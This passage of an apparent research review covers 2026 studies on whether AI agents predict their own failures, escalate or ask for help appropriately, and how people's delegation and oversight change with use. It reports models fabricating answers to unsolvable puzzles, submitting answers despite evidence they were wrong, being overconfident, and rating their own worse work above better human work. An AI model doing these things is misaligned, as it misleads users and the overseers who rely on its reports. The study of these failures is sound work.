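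Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. When they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%. This may be partly because their estimates came from a separate agent reading a record of unfinished work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. The two studies also used different models and tasks. The change in confidence did not reliably separate successes from failures in either study. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed.

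In one study of long research tasks, such estimates became useful only at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five models with downloadable weights difficult questions, most of which required many web searches. They recorded the models' stated confidence at every step, along with several measures based on token probabilities. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way the highest average was still below 0.70. At the end, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85.

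Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to how often agents change direction. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, and then tried other combinations of the clues. Its confidence had fallen to 55% by the search that led to the right man. On one of the three question sets, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5. Confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. Confidence became a much better guide after the last change of direction.

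The final estimates were far better here than in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, where the AUROC after the attempt was at most 0.58 with the ordinary review. This is probably because an agent can check a candidate headmaster against every clue in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a test that the reviewer hasn't seen. An agent that has found no good candidate also has an obvious reason to doubt its answer.

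Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than stepping in halfway. A person could take over at that point instead. This is a good way to catch bad answers, but only after the agent has finished its first attempt.

### Models that won't give up and models that look for help

Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about whether models recognise their limits. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles in which they had to combine three to eight numbers to reach a target. When DeepSeek-R1 couldn't make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, it made up an expression and claimed that it equalled 0.3, when its real value was 0.6. Five other models almost never declined a puzzle under ordinary instructions. Even when told that they could admit defeat, they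 still made more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles.

In *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), four models could either answer difficult science questions directly or search for outside information. They searched more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right, by 27 to 36 percentage points depending on the model.

Both studies used Qwen3 models, including three of the same sizes, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies differed in what the models had to give up, since a model that searches can still get the question right, while one that declines a puzzle has no chance of solving it. It may also be easier for a model to notice that it doesn't know a fact than that it can't find a solution, because the next combination of numbers it tries might always work.

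The studies also report different statistics, and the results look more alike when put on the same scale. If a model searches on a share $a$ of the questions it gets wrong and a share $b$ of those it gets right, then treating each search as a prediction of failure gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+(a-b)}{2}.$$

A difference of 27 to 36 points therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. Guan and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3-32B, in more detail after telling it that it could decline puzzles. Among the hardest puzzles, it declined about 30% of those it couldn't reliably solve and 10% of those it could, which by the same calculation is an AUROC of about 0.60. Both studies found a weak signal of coming failure, though Ye and colleagues emphasize that the signal exists, while Guan and colleagues emphasize how many failures it misses.

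Guan and colleagues counted a puzzle as solvable only if the model got it right in more than half of repeated attempts, so a puzzle it solved four times in ten counted as unsolvable. Trying such a puzzle is a mistake only if a wrong answer has serious consequences. Neither study collected forecasts in the strict sense, because the models searched or gave up while already working on the problem. Whether an agent in the middle of a real job acts on its doubts by asking a person is a separate question.

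### Training models to predict failure

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model never gains by declining. Guan and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these payoffs, which the contract experiment also used, declining is the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%.

The new reward wasn't enough by itself, because a model that never declines gives the training no refusals to reward. Guan and colleagues therefore took failed attempts and replaced the final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried. They added these to the training data with a reward of 0. After training, the share of unsuccessful responses that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 65.5% to 7% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1% for the larger one. Both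 models solved about as many puzzles as before.

This is an impressive change, but number puzzles are a favourable case because a model can check its arithmetic before answering more easily than it could check a legal argument. The trained models also decline only after trying the task, so they spare the user a wrong answer but still use some of the computation a full attempt would take.

An earlier method, *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), needs no correct answers. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, judges each one eight times, and earns a higher reward the more its judgements agree. The reported gain of 28% is relative, since a small Llama model rose from about 34% to 43% on a test of whether its feasibility judgements are consistent. Because the method rewards consistency rather than accuracy, a model that calls a task feasible all eight times would get the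 full reward even if it then failed the task. There was also a smaller gain on an outside test of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the method taught something beyond consistency, but not how to forecast success.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains forecasts directly on results. The agent states a confidence $c$ with every action. When the task ends, $Y$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. As in RLCR's training on single answers, the reward for every step falls with the squared difference between the two:

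$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

A model gets the highest average score by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is 30%, a model that states 30% scores 0.79 on average, and one that states 90% scores 0.43.

Hathidara first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recordings of attempts at three kinds of simulated task. The table shows the AUROC of the model's confidence across all steps.

| Task | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, adjusted for both |
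|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text adventures | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Failing attempts tend to run longer, so a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output (fourth column) predicted failure better than the trained agent did on chores and adventures. Some of the agent's apparent ability to predict failure could have come from the same pattern, and this caveat applies to all such results. With this effect removed (last column), the agent's confidence was still more informative than before training.

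Hathidara then trained the agent while it did the chores. In the first three steps, four versions of the reward raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between confidence and success falling from 42 points to under 12. The agent completed about as many chores as before.

The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could tell this from the first step. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That makes it hard to know when to restart an agent, but deciding whether a person or an AI system should get a task only requires predicting which tasks the AI will fail. So a modest gain in AUROC may be more useful for assigning tasks than it looks, if larger models can learn to predict their failures on real work.

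Besides training, measuring an agent's internal activity can give a better signal. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that such measurements indicate confidence far more reliably than the text the agent produces. A company that runs its own model could use them, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't take them.

### The newest models and their own work

Developers have since replaced the main models in these forecasting experiments, including the newest that Barkan and colleagues tested (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The training experiments used small models, some from 2024. The exact amounts of overconfidence therefore don't apply to current systems. Overconfidence differed greatly between models and didn't fall steadily with capability, so it would be unwise to assume either that newer models are no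 longer overconfident or that they are as overconfident as the ones tested.

Some more recent evidence covers how models judge finished work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks are realistic but few. An earlier round included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) and had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

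A model can prefer its own work without bias if that work is better, but Epoch's finding is more troubling because the human work was better. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce models' bias toward their own work and can make it worse.

Models don't always favour their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet instructions that anyone could check. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't explain overconfidence in general.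 Models may judge their own work more fairly when there is a clear standard to apply than when quality is a matter of judgement, as it often is in research and design.

Overconfidence makes the AI's chance of success look too high, and self-preference can make the person's work look worse than it is, so both make it more likely that tasks go to the AI. A manager who wants to know whether an AI or an employee writes better reports should ask someone who doesn't know who wrote which report, rather than that AI.

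## Do AI agents ask for help at the right moments?

Suppose an agent has to book a visitor a hotel near the office, and the company has two offices. To ask well, the agent first has to notice that the request doesn't say which office. It then has to judge whether a wrong booking would be bad enough to justify interrupting someone, which depends on whether the hotel gives refunds. It also has to choose whom to ask and when, in this case the visitor's host, before paying. An agent can be good at one of these skills and bad at the others, so whether agents seem to ask at the right moments depends a lot on which skill an experiment tests.

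### The point at which models stop escalating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju mainly tested how language models weigh acting alone against asking for help. Eight models from four families predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

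Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the hint rose, but the models switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at very different points. The last column shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for the model's switching point to be right, based on the threshold $1-c/w$.

| Model | Accuracy at which it switches | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
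| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The figures over 100% come from fitting a straight line to each model's choices. They mean the model would probably escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT model was less cautious. None of the switching points is a mistake in itself, because these prompts didn't mention costs. But a company that replaces one model with another from the same developer could get far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

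The researchers then told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
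| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only with both changes. A model seems to need both the costs and room to calculate with them.

### Arithmetic and self-knowledge

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation. The model works out the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiplies it by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is more than 1. With a hint of 91% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so it acts. After this training, the model chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on the film choices, which it hadn't trained on.

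Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing 75% to 85%, which tended to be too high. This does little harm if an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, because the threshold is then 98% and both the true and the invented figures usually fall below it. If an error costs only four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%, which is close to the invented figures, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

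So the training taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate its own accuracy. A company can get around this by measuring how often the model is right on each kind of case and putting that number in the prompt. Or it can have ordinary software make the comparison, which may be safer because models can choose badly even with all the numbers.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, but asking the expert lost the model points. With the largest deduction, a model that asked scored at most −0.5 points, while one that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. The models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time, depending on the model.

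All seven agents asked for help more often when they were less confident, but the expert's stated accuracy hardly affected how often they asked. When asking was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, their rate of asking should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

Results on a set of number problems suggest that the models go wrong when combining accuracies and costs into an expected score for each action. They picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. They picked the better action 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when given the expected scores, but only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when given the accuracies and costs.

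In a further test, eight models could pass trivia questions to a larger model. A simple external rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did at least as well using only each model's average accuracy as it did using the model's confidence in each question, so all of the gain came from comparing expected scores. Larger models may be better at deciding when to ask, but when You and colleagues tested 46 models, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time even when the penalty was high enough that asking was always the worse choice.

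### Noticing that something is missing

The prompts in these experiments offer a choice between answering and asking, but an agent doing an ordinary job has to notice for itself when a question is needed. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do. They took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models can usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is for statistics about northern California schools but names southern ones.

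Agents could ask questions through a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool used another language model, which supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Asking everything at the start isn't a solution, because many gaps become apparent only after the work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

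The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, has to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

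Success fell from 75–89% to 4–24% across both kinds of task. The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent resolves 61% of gaps and a task has four. If gaps and attempts are independent, the agent resolves all four 14% of the time in a single attempt, and 36% of the time in at least one of three attempts. The 36% is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks. An agent that asks about three gaps and guesses the fourth wrong gets no credit, although in real work its result might need only a small correction.

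The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and went ahead on wrong assumptions. GPT-5.4, for example, used a column called "economic_resilience" despite having information that it did not exist in the production database. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task but didn't always act on its doubts. In 8 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

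### Why useless questions have to count

Trinh and colleagues score the asking itself with ASK-F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are about a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. ASK-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ASK-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve four gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's ASK-F1 score is only 14.5%. If only recall counted, the best strategy would be to ask about everything, and answering the questions would take a person longer than doing the task.

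ASK-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight whatever the stakes, so it can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks two questions, both relevant, scores 67%. Another asks twelve and resolves all four gaps but scores 50%, even though only it can finish the task. If each question costs $5 and a failed task costs $500, the first agent costs $510 and the second $60. If a failed task costs only $20, the first agent is cheaper, at $30 against $60. When the rough costs of errors and interruptions are known, total cost is therefore a better way to compare agents.

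### Training agents to ask, and the newest models

Trinh and colleagues also used the benchmark to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model, by reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all went up. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the models had probably learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

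This reward determines how readily an agent should interrupt the user. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and a useless one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, Grok 4.7 at 76% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. The best agents now solve about as many tasks by asking as the earlier models solved with full information. The comparison is imperfect, because the score of Claude Opus 4.6 has also risen, from 24% to 38%, though it is not a new model. Developers may also have trained on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. Still,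 the two older GPT models have almost the same scores as before, so most of the improvement is probably real.

### Lucky guesses and badly aimed questions

HiL-Bench's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck. Other recent tests, in which agents use websites and phones on a person's behalf, are less encouraging.

In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents choose items on websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. Four models each did 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, and chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78 runs, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. It had received a clarifying answer first only three times. A benchmark that scores only the outcome would count all 78 as equally good.

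Guessing is sometimes reasonable, though. These agents were right 70% of the time, which is good enough if the user can easily return a wrong item but not if a mistake is expensive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this tradeoff into a method for deciding when to ask. The method treats acting on a guess as another way to find out what the user wants, because the user may correct the result, but this helps only if the action is reversible.

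When agents do ask questions, many are useless. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users leave some requirements unstated, mostly when they want information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

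An agent should also check whether it can find the answer without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent could infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. Even the best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. So agents ask about things they already know and fail to ask about things they can't find out themselves. A general instruction to ask more often, or less often, would fix only one of these problems.

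### Asking the person who is closer

Sometimes an agent has all the information it needs but must decide whether the person is better placed to act. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Takes the Lead?* with a maze in which an AI model and a person each control a figure. Only one figure can move per turn, and the game ends when either reaches the target. Each turn, the model can move its own figure, tell the person to move in a suggested direction, or hand over the move without a suggestion. The table shows how often four models involved the person on the first move.

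| Model | Mazes solved alone | AI's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mostly when it helped. Command R, the weak model, involved the person more often (on 42.5% of first moves, compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol), but did so regardless of whose route was shorter. How often an agent asks for help is therefore a poor measure of how well it collaborates.

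No model handed over the first move without suggesting a direction. That is sensible here, because the model could see the whole maze and the person could see only the area around their figure.

The experiment is small and unusually easy for the models. The four players had all co-written the paper, the mazes were five by five, and the prompt called the person a "teammate" without saying they were human. More importantly, a model could count steps to find out who was better placed. In most jobs, it would have to estimate its own chance of success and the person's, which is much harder.

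### Asking now or working a little longer

An agent in the middle of a job can also put off the decision. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), this is an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing when to stop gathering information and act. Let $p$ be the agent's current chance of finishing correctly, $q$ the helper's chance, $c$ the cost of asking and $w$ the cost of an error, as before. If $n$ steps remain and each costs $k$, handing the job over now is better than finishing alone when

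$$p<q-\frac{c}{w}+\frac{nk}{w}.$$

At the last step, $n$ is zero and the threshold is the same as the one given earlier for a fallible person. The extra term is there because handing over early avoids the remaining steps.

But the agent could also work one more step and then decide. In a simulation with 40 steps that each took little effort, the agent started with a 60% chance of success and the helper was right 90% of the time. The formula set the threshold for handing over at 83% at the first step, so the agent handed over most cases almost at once and got 93.4% of cases right. Under the best policy, the threshold rose slowly from 2% to 8%, then jumped to 75% at the last step. The agent therefore handed a case over early only if success had become very unlikely. This policy got 96.0% of cases right and used less effort on work and handovers.

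Waiting is useful here because each step is cheap and gives evidence about whether the agent will succeed. When Shaikh made the steps ten times as expensive, the best policy was to hand over almost everything early. The model assumes that only a wrong final answer does harm, so it doesn't cover irreversible steps along the way.

In the simulation, accuracy also fell when the agent was confidently wrong, from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the failing cases gave the same signals as successful ones. The agent asked for help in 37% of cases rather than 47%, although it needed help just as much.

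Shaikh tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on two small coding models, using the larger model as the helper instead of a person. The smaller model solved 62.3% of 257 tasks alone. When it handed over 37% of the tasks partway through, the pair solved 74.7% and wrote slightly fewer words of code and text in total than the smaller model had alone. Comparing word counts favors the pair, because each word from the larger model takes more computation to produce. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so better timing could not have helped with those.

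### One person and several agents

People increasingly run several agents at once, and answering one agent's question then delays answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that need answers from the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's model, an agent that lacks information can search existing records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on that information. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

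One might expect an agent with other work to do to ask later, since it isn't stuck. The opposite can be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search, costing 0.1, is enough to find out. The person is free half the time. Each period of delay costs 1, as do sending a question and answering it. The expected costs are then:

| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
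|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with nothing else to do should search, but the one with work left should ask immediately, because it can keep working while the person answers but not while it searches. Its chance of needing an answer from the person rises from 50% to 75%, so the better policy here interrupts the person more often. The advantage is tiny in this example, but it shows that fewer questions aren't always better.

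Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting for a person, it is not always best to give each one a priority based on that task alone and answer the highest first. Suppose task A is urgent, task B is less urgent, and the chance of finding the answer in the records is 75% for A and 10% for B. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which only the person can resolve. The person should then answer B first, because the answer to A will probably be found in the records, leaving the person free for C.

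One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was only 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of simple rules such as searching once and then asking. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers, with a script in place of the person. When the person was rarely free and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2% less than one that ignored the other agents. The saving varied a lot across the ten sets of tasks, and it was zero when the person was always free and searching was expensive.

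These gains depend on the strong assumptions that each agent knows from the start exactly what it is missing and how likely the records are to contain it, and that it never goes ahead on a guess. Even a system that schedules questions this well would not help with the "quick pit stops" if the agent chose its own definition of "quick" and never sent a question.

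## How do people's delegation choices change with experience?

A claims handler who is new to a piece of software may check all its decisions, and six months later check only one in five. The handler may be responding sensibly to the software's good record, or may be bored. Trust tracks reliability if people rely on an AI more for the tasks it does well, and if their estimates of its accuracy improve with experience. But trust can also drift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It may rise after a long period in which nobody noticed a mistake, or fall so far after one memorable error that people abandon a good system.

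The amount of checking doesn't show which of these has happened. Suppose the handler catches every error in the claims they check. If the software is wrong on 1% of claims, checking one in five lets through 8 errors per 1,000 claims, which may be acceptable. If it is wrong on 10%, the same rate of checking lets through 80. To distinguish these cases, someone has to find the right answer for a random sample of claims, including ones the handler didn't check. Because people can keep opening files after they have stopped reading them, it also helps to plant known errors and see whether experienced handlers catch as many as newcomers do.

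### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments on trust in algorithms had conflicting results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants watched a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

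In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person.

Both findings can be true, because aversion was strongest after people had watched an algorithm make mistakes, and someone who has never seen it fail may still expect it to do better than a person. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, also point to research in which people relied on algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, and argue that differences like this explain much of the conflict between the findings.

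People with algorithm aversion become less willing to delegate to an algorithm after seeing it work, even when it has just outperformed the alternative and they have good reason to choose it. A little control seems to reduce this aversion. According to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People who use AI agents can usually reject, redirect or interrupt the work, which may be one reason many keep delegating to agents they have seen fail.

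### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

A language model can do many kinds of task, unlike a forecasting algorithm, which does one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant with a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Over 30 trials, participants estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

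Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone might expect 80% accuracy as firmly as if they had already seen eight right answers out of ten. If they then see ten more answers and five are right, the combined record is 13 out of 20, so their estimate should fall to 65%. At half the rate, it would fall only to 72.5%.

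An estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was 90% accurate rather than 60% would therefore start the travel-planning task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational choice, which seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is often somewhat more likely to be good at another. But AI models' abilities are uneven, and people update slowly, so wrong first impressions last. These impressions matter because people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted their delegation better than confidence in their own ability did, and the photograph experiments showed that this confidence is often misplaced.

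### Trust, habit and the choice of teammate

People may also delegate more as a session goes on without reporting more trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 people at an Italian technical university, most of them computer science students, each watched seven short videos. After each video, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI, rated their trust from 0 to 4, and said how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its output in 59% of cases, to reject its help in 29%, and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they reported the highest level of trust, they chose to verify in 37 of 64 cases.

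When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a more hands-off option were 15 times as high, which would turn a 20% chance into 79%. This compares people with themselves, so the odds were higher not just because more trusting people delegate more. After accounting for trust, the odds also rose by 22% with each successive video, which would turn a 20% chance on the first video into 45% by the seventh.

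This may be habit, but it could also be tiredness or familiarity with the task. More than half of the participants also saw the videos in the same order, so they may have delegated more because of the content of the later videos. Chiatti and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a job is at stake.

People also seem more willing to delegate work to an AI than to a colleague. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, an experiment first posted in 2025, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. People with an AI partner delegated 17% more work, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and produced 50% more advertisements each.

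In an experiment by Ju and Aral, teams of people and AI produced better text but worse images than teams made up only of people. Teams that delegated more had better text but not better images, so it was probably better to delegate the writing and keep the choice of images. Teams that delegated more also produced advertisements that were more alike. When the researchers ran the advertisements on X, with about five million impressions, the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Ju and Aral suggest that delegating to an AI avoids the social problems of delegating to a person, such as seeming unfair or owing a favour. If so, people may delegate more to an AI than to a person from the first day, before they have any evidence of its reliability.

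### What changes over months of use

The main evidence on long-term use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other companies' agents that run on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. They could also interrupt Claude during a turn, the period from when it starts working until it stops.

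| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Other agents' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

The first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience, while the third compares tasks. Claude estimated the third row's figures from records of individual tool calls. It sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was, so the true figures may be lower.

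Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and the experiments in the previous section show why the number of questions is a poor measure of whether it does.

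Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or started giving it larger jobs.

Only an estimated 0.8% of the other agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the chance of taking at least one grows with the length of the job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would have none and some would have many.

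### Better supervision or complacency?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation and rule out the idea that experienced users simply leave the agent unattended.

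Anthropic's data also fit growing complacency. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who auto-approves can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even as people catch fewer mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 turns go wrong. A new user stops 12 by refusing an action and 5 by interrupting, so 3 get through. An experienced user refuses nothing and interrupts 9, so 11 get through. But if the experienced user gives clearer instructions and only 10 turns go wrong, 9 interruptions miss just one. Anthropic doesn't report how many turns went wrong, so its data can't distinguish these cases.

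The users being compared also differ. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have auto-approved more from the beginning, and users who had bad experiences may have left. Some of the increase may also come from people finding a setting they had already wanted. Not every interruption is supervision, since 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

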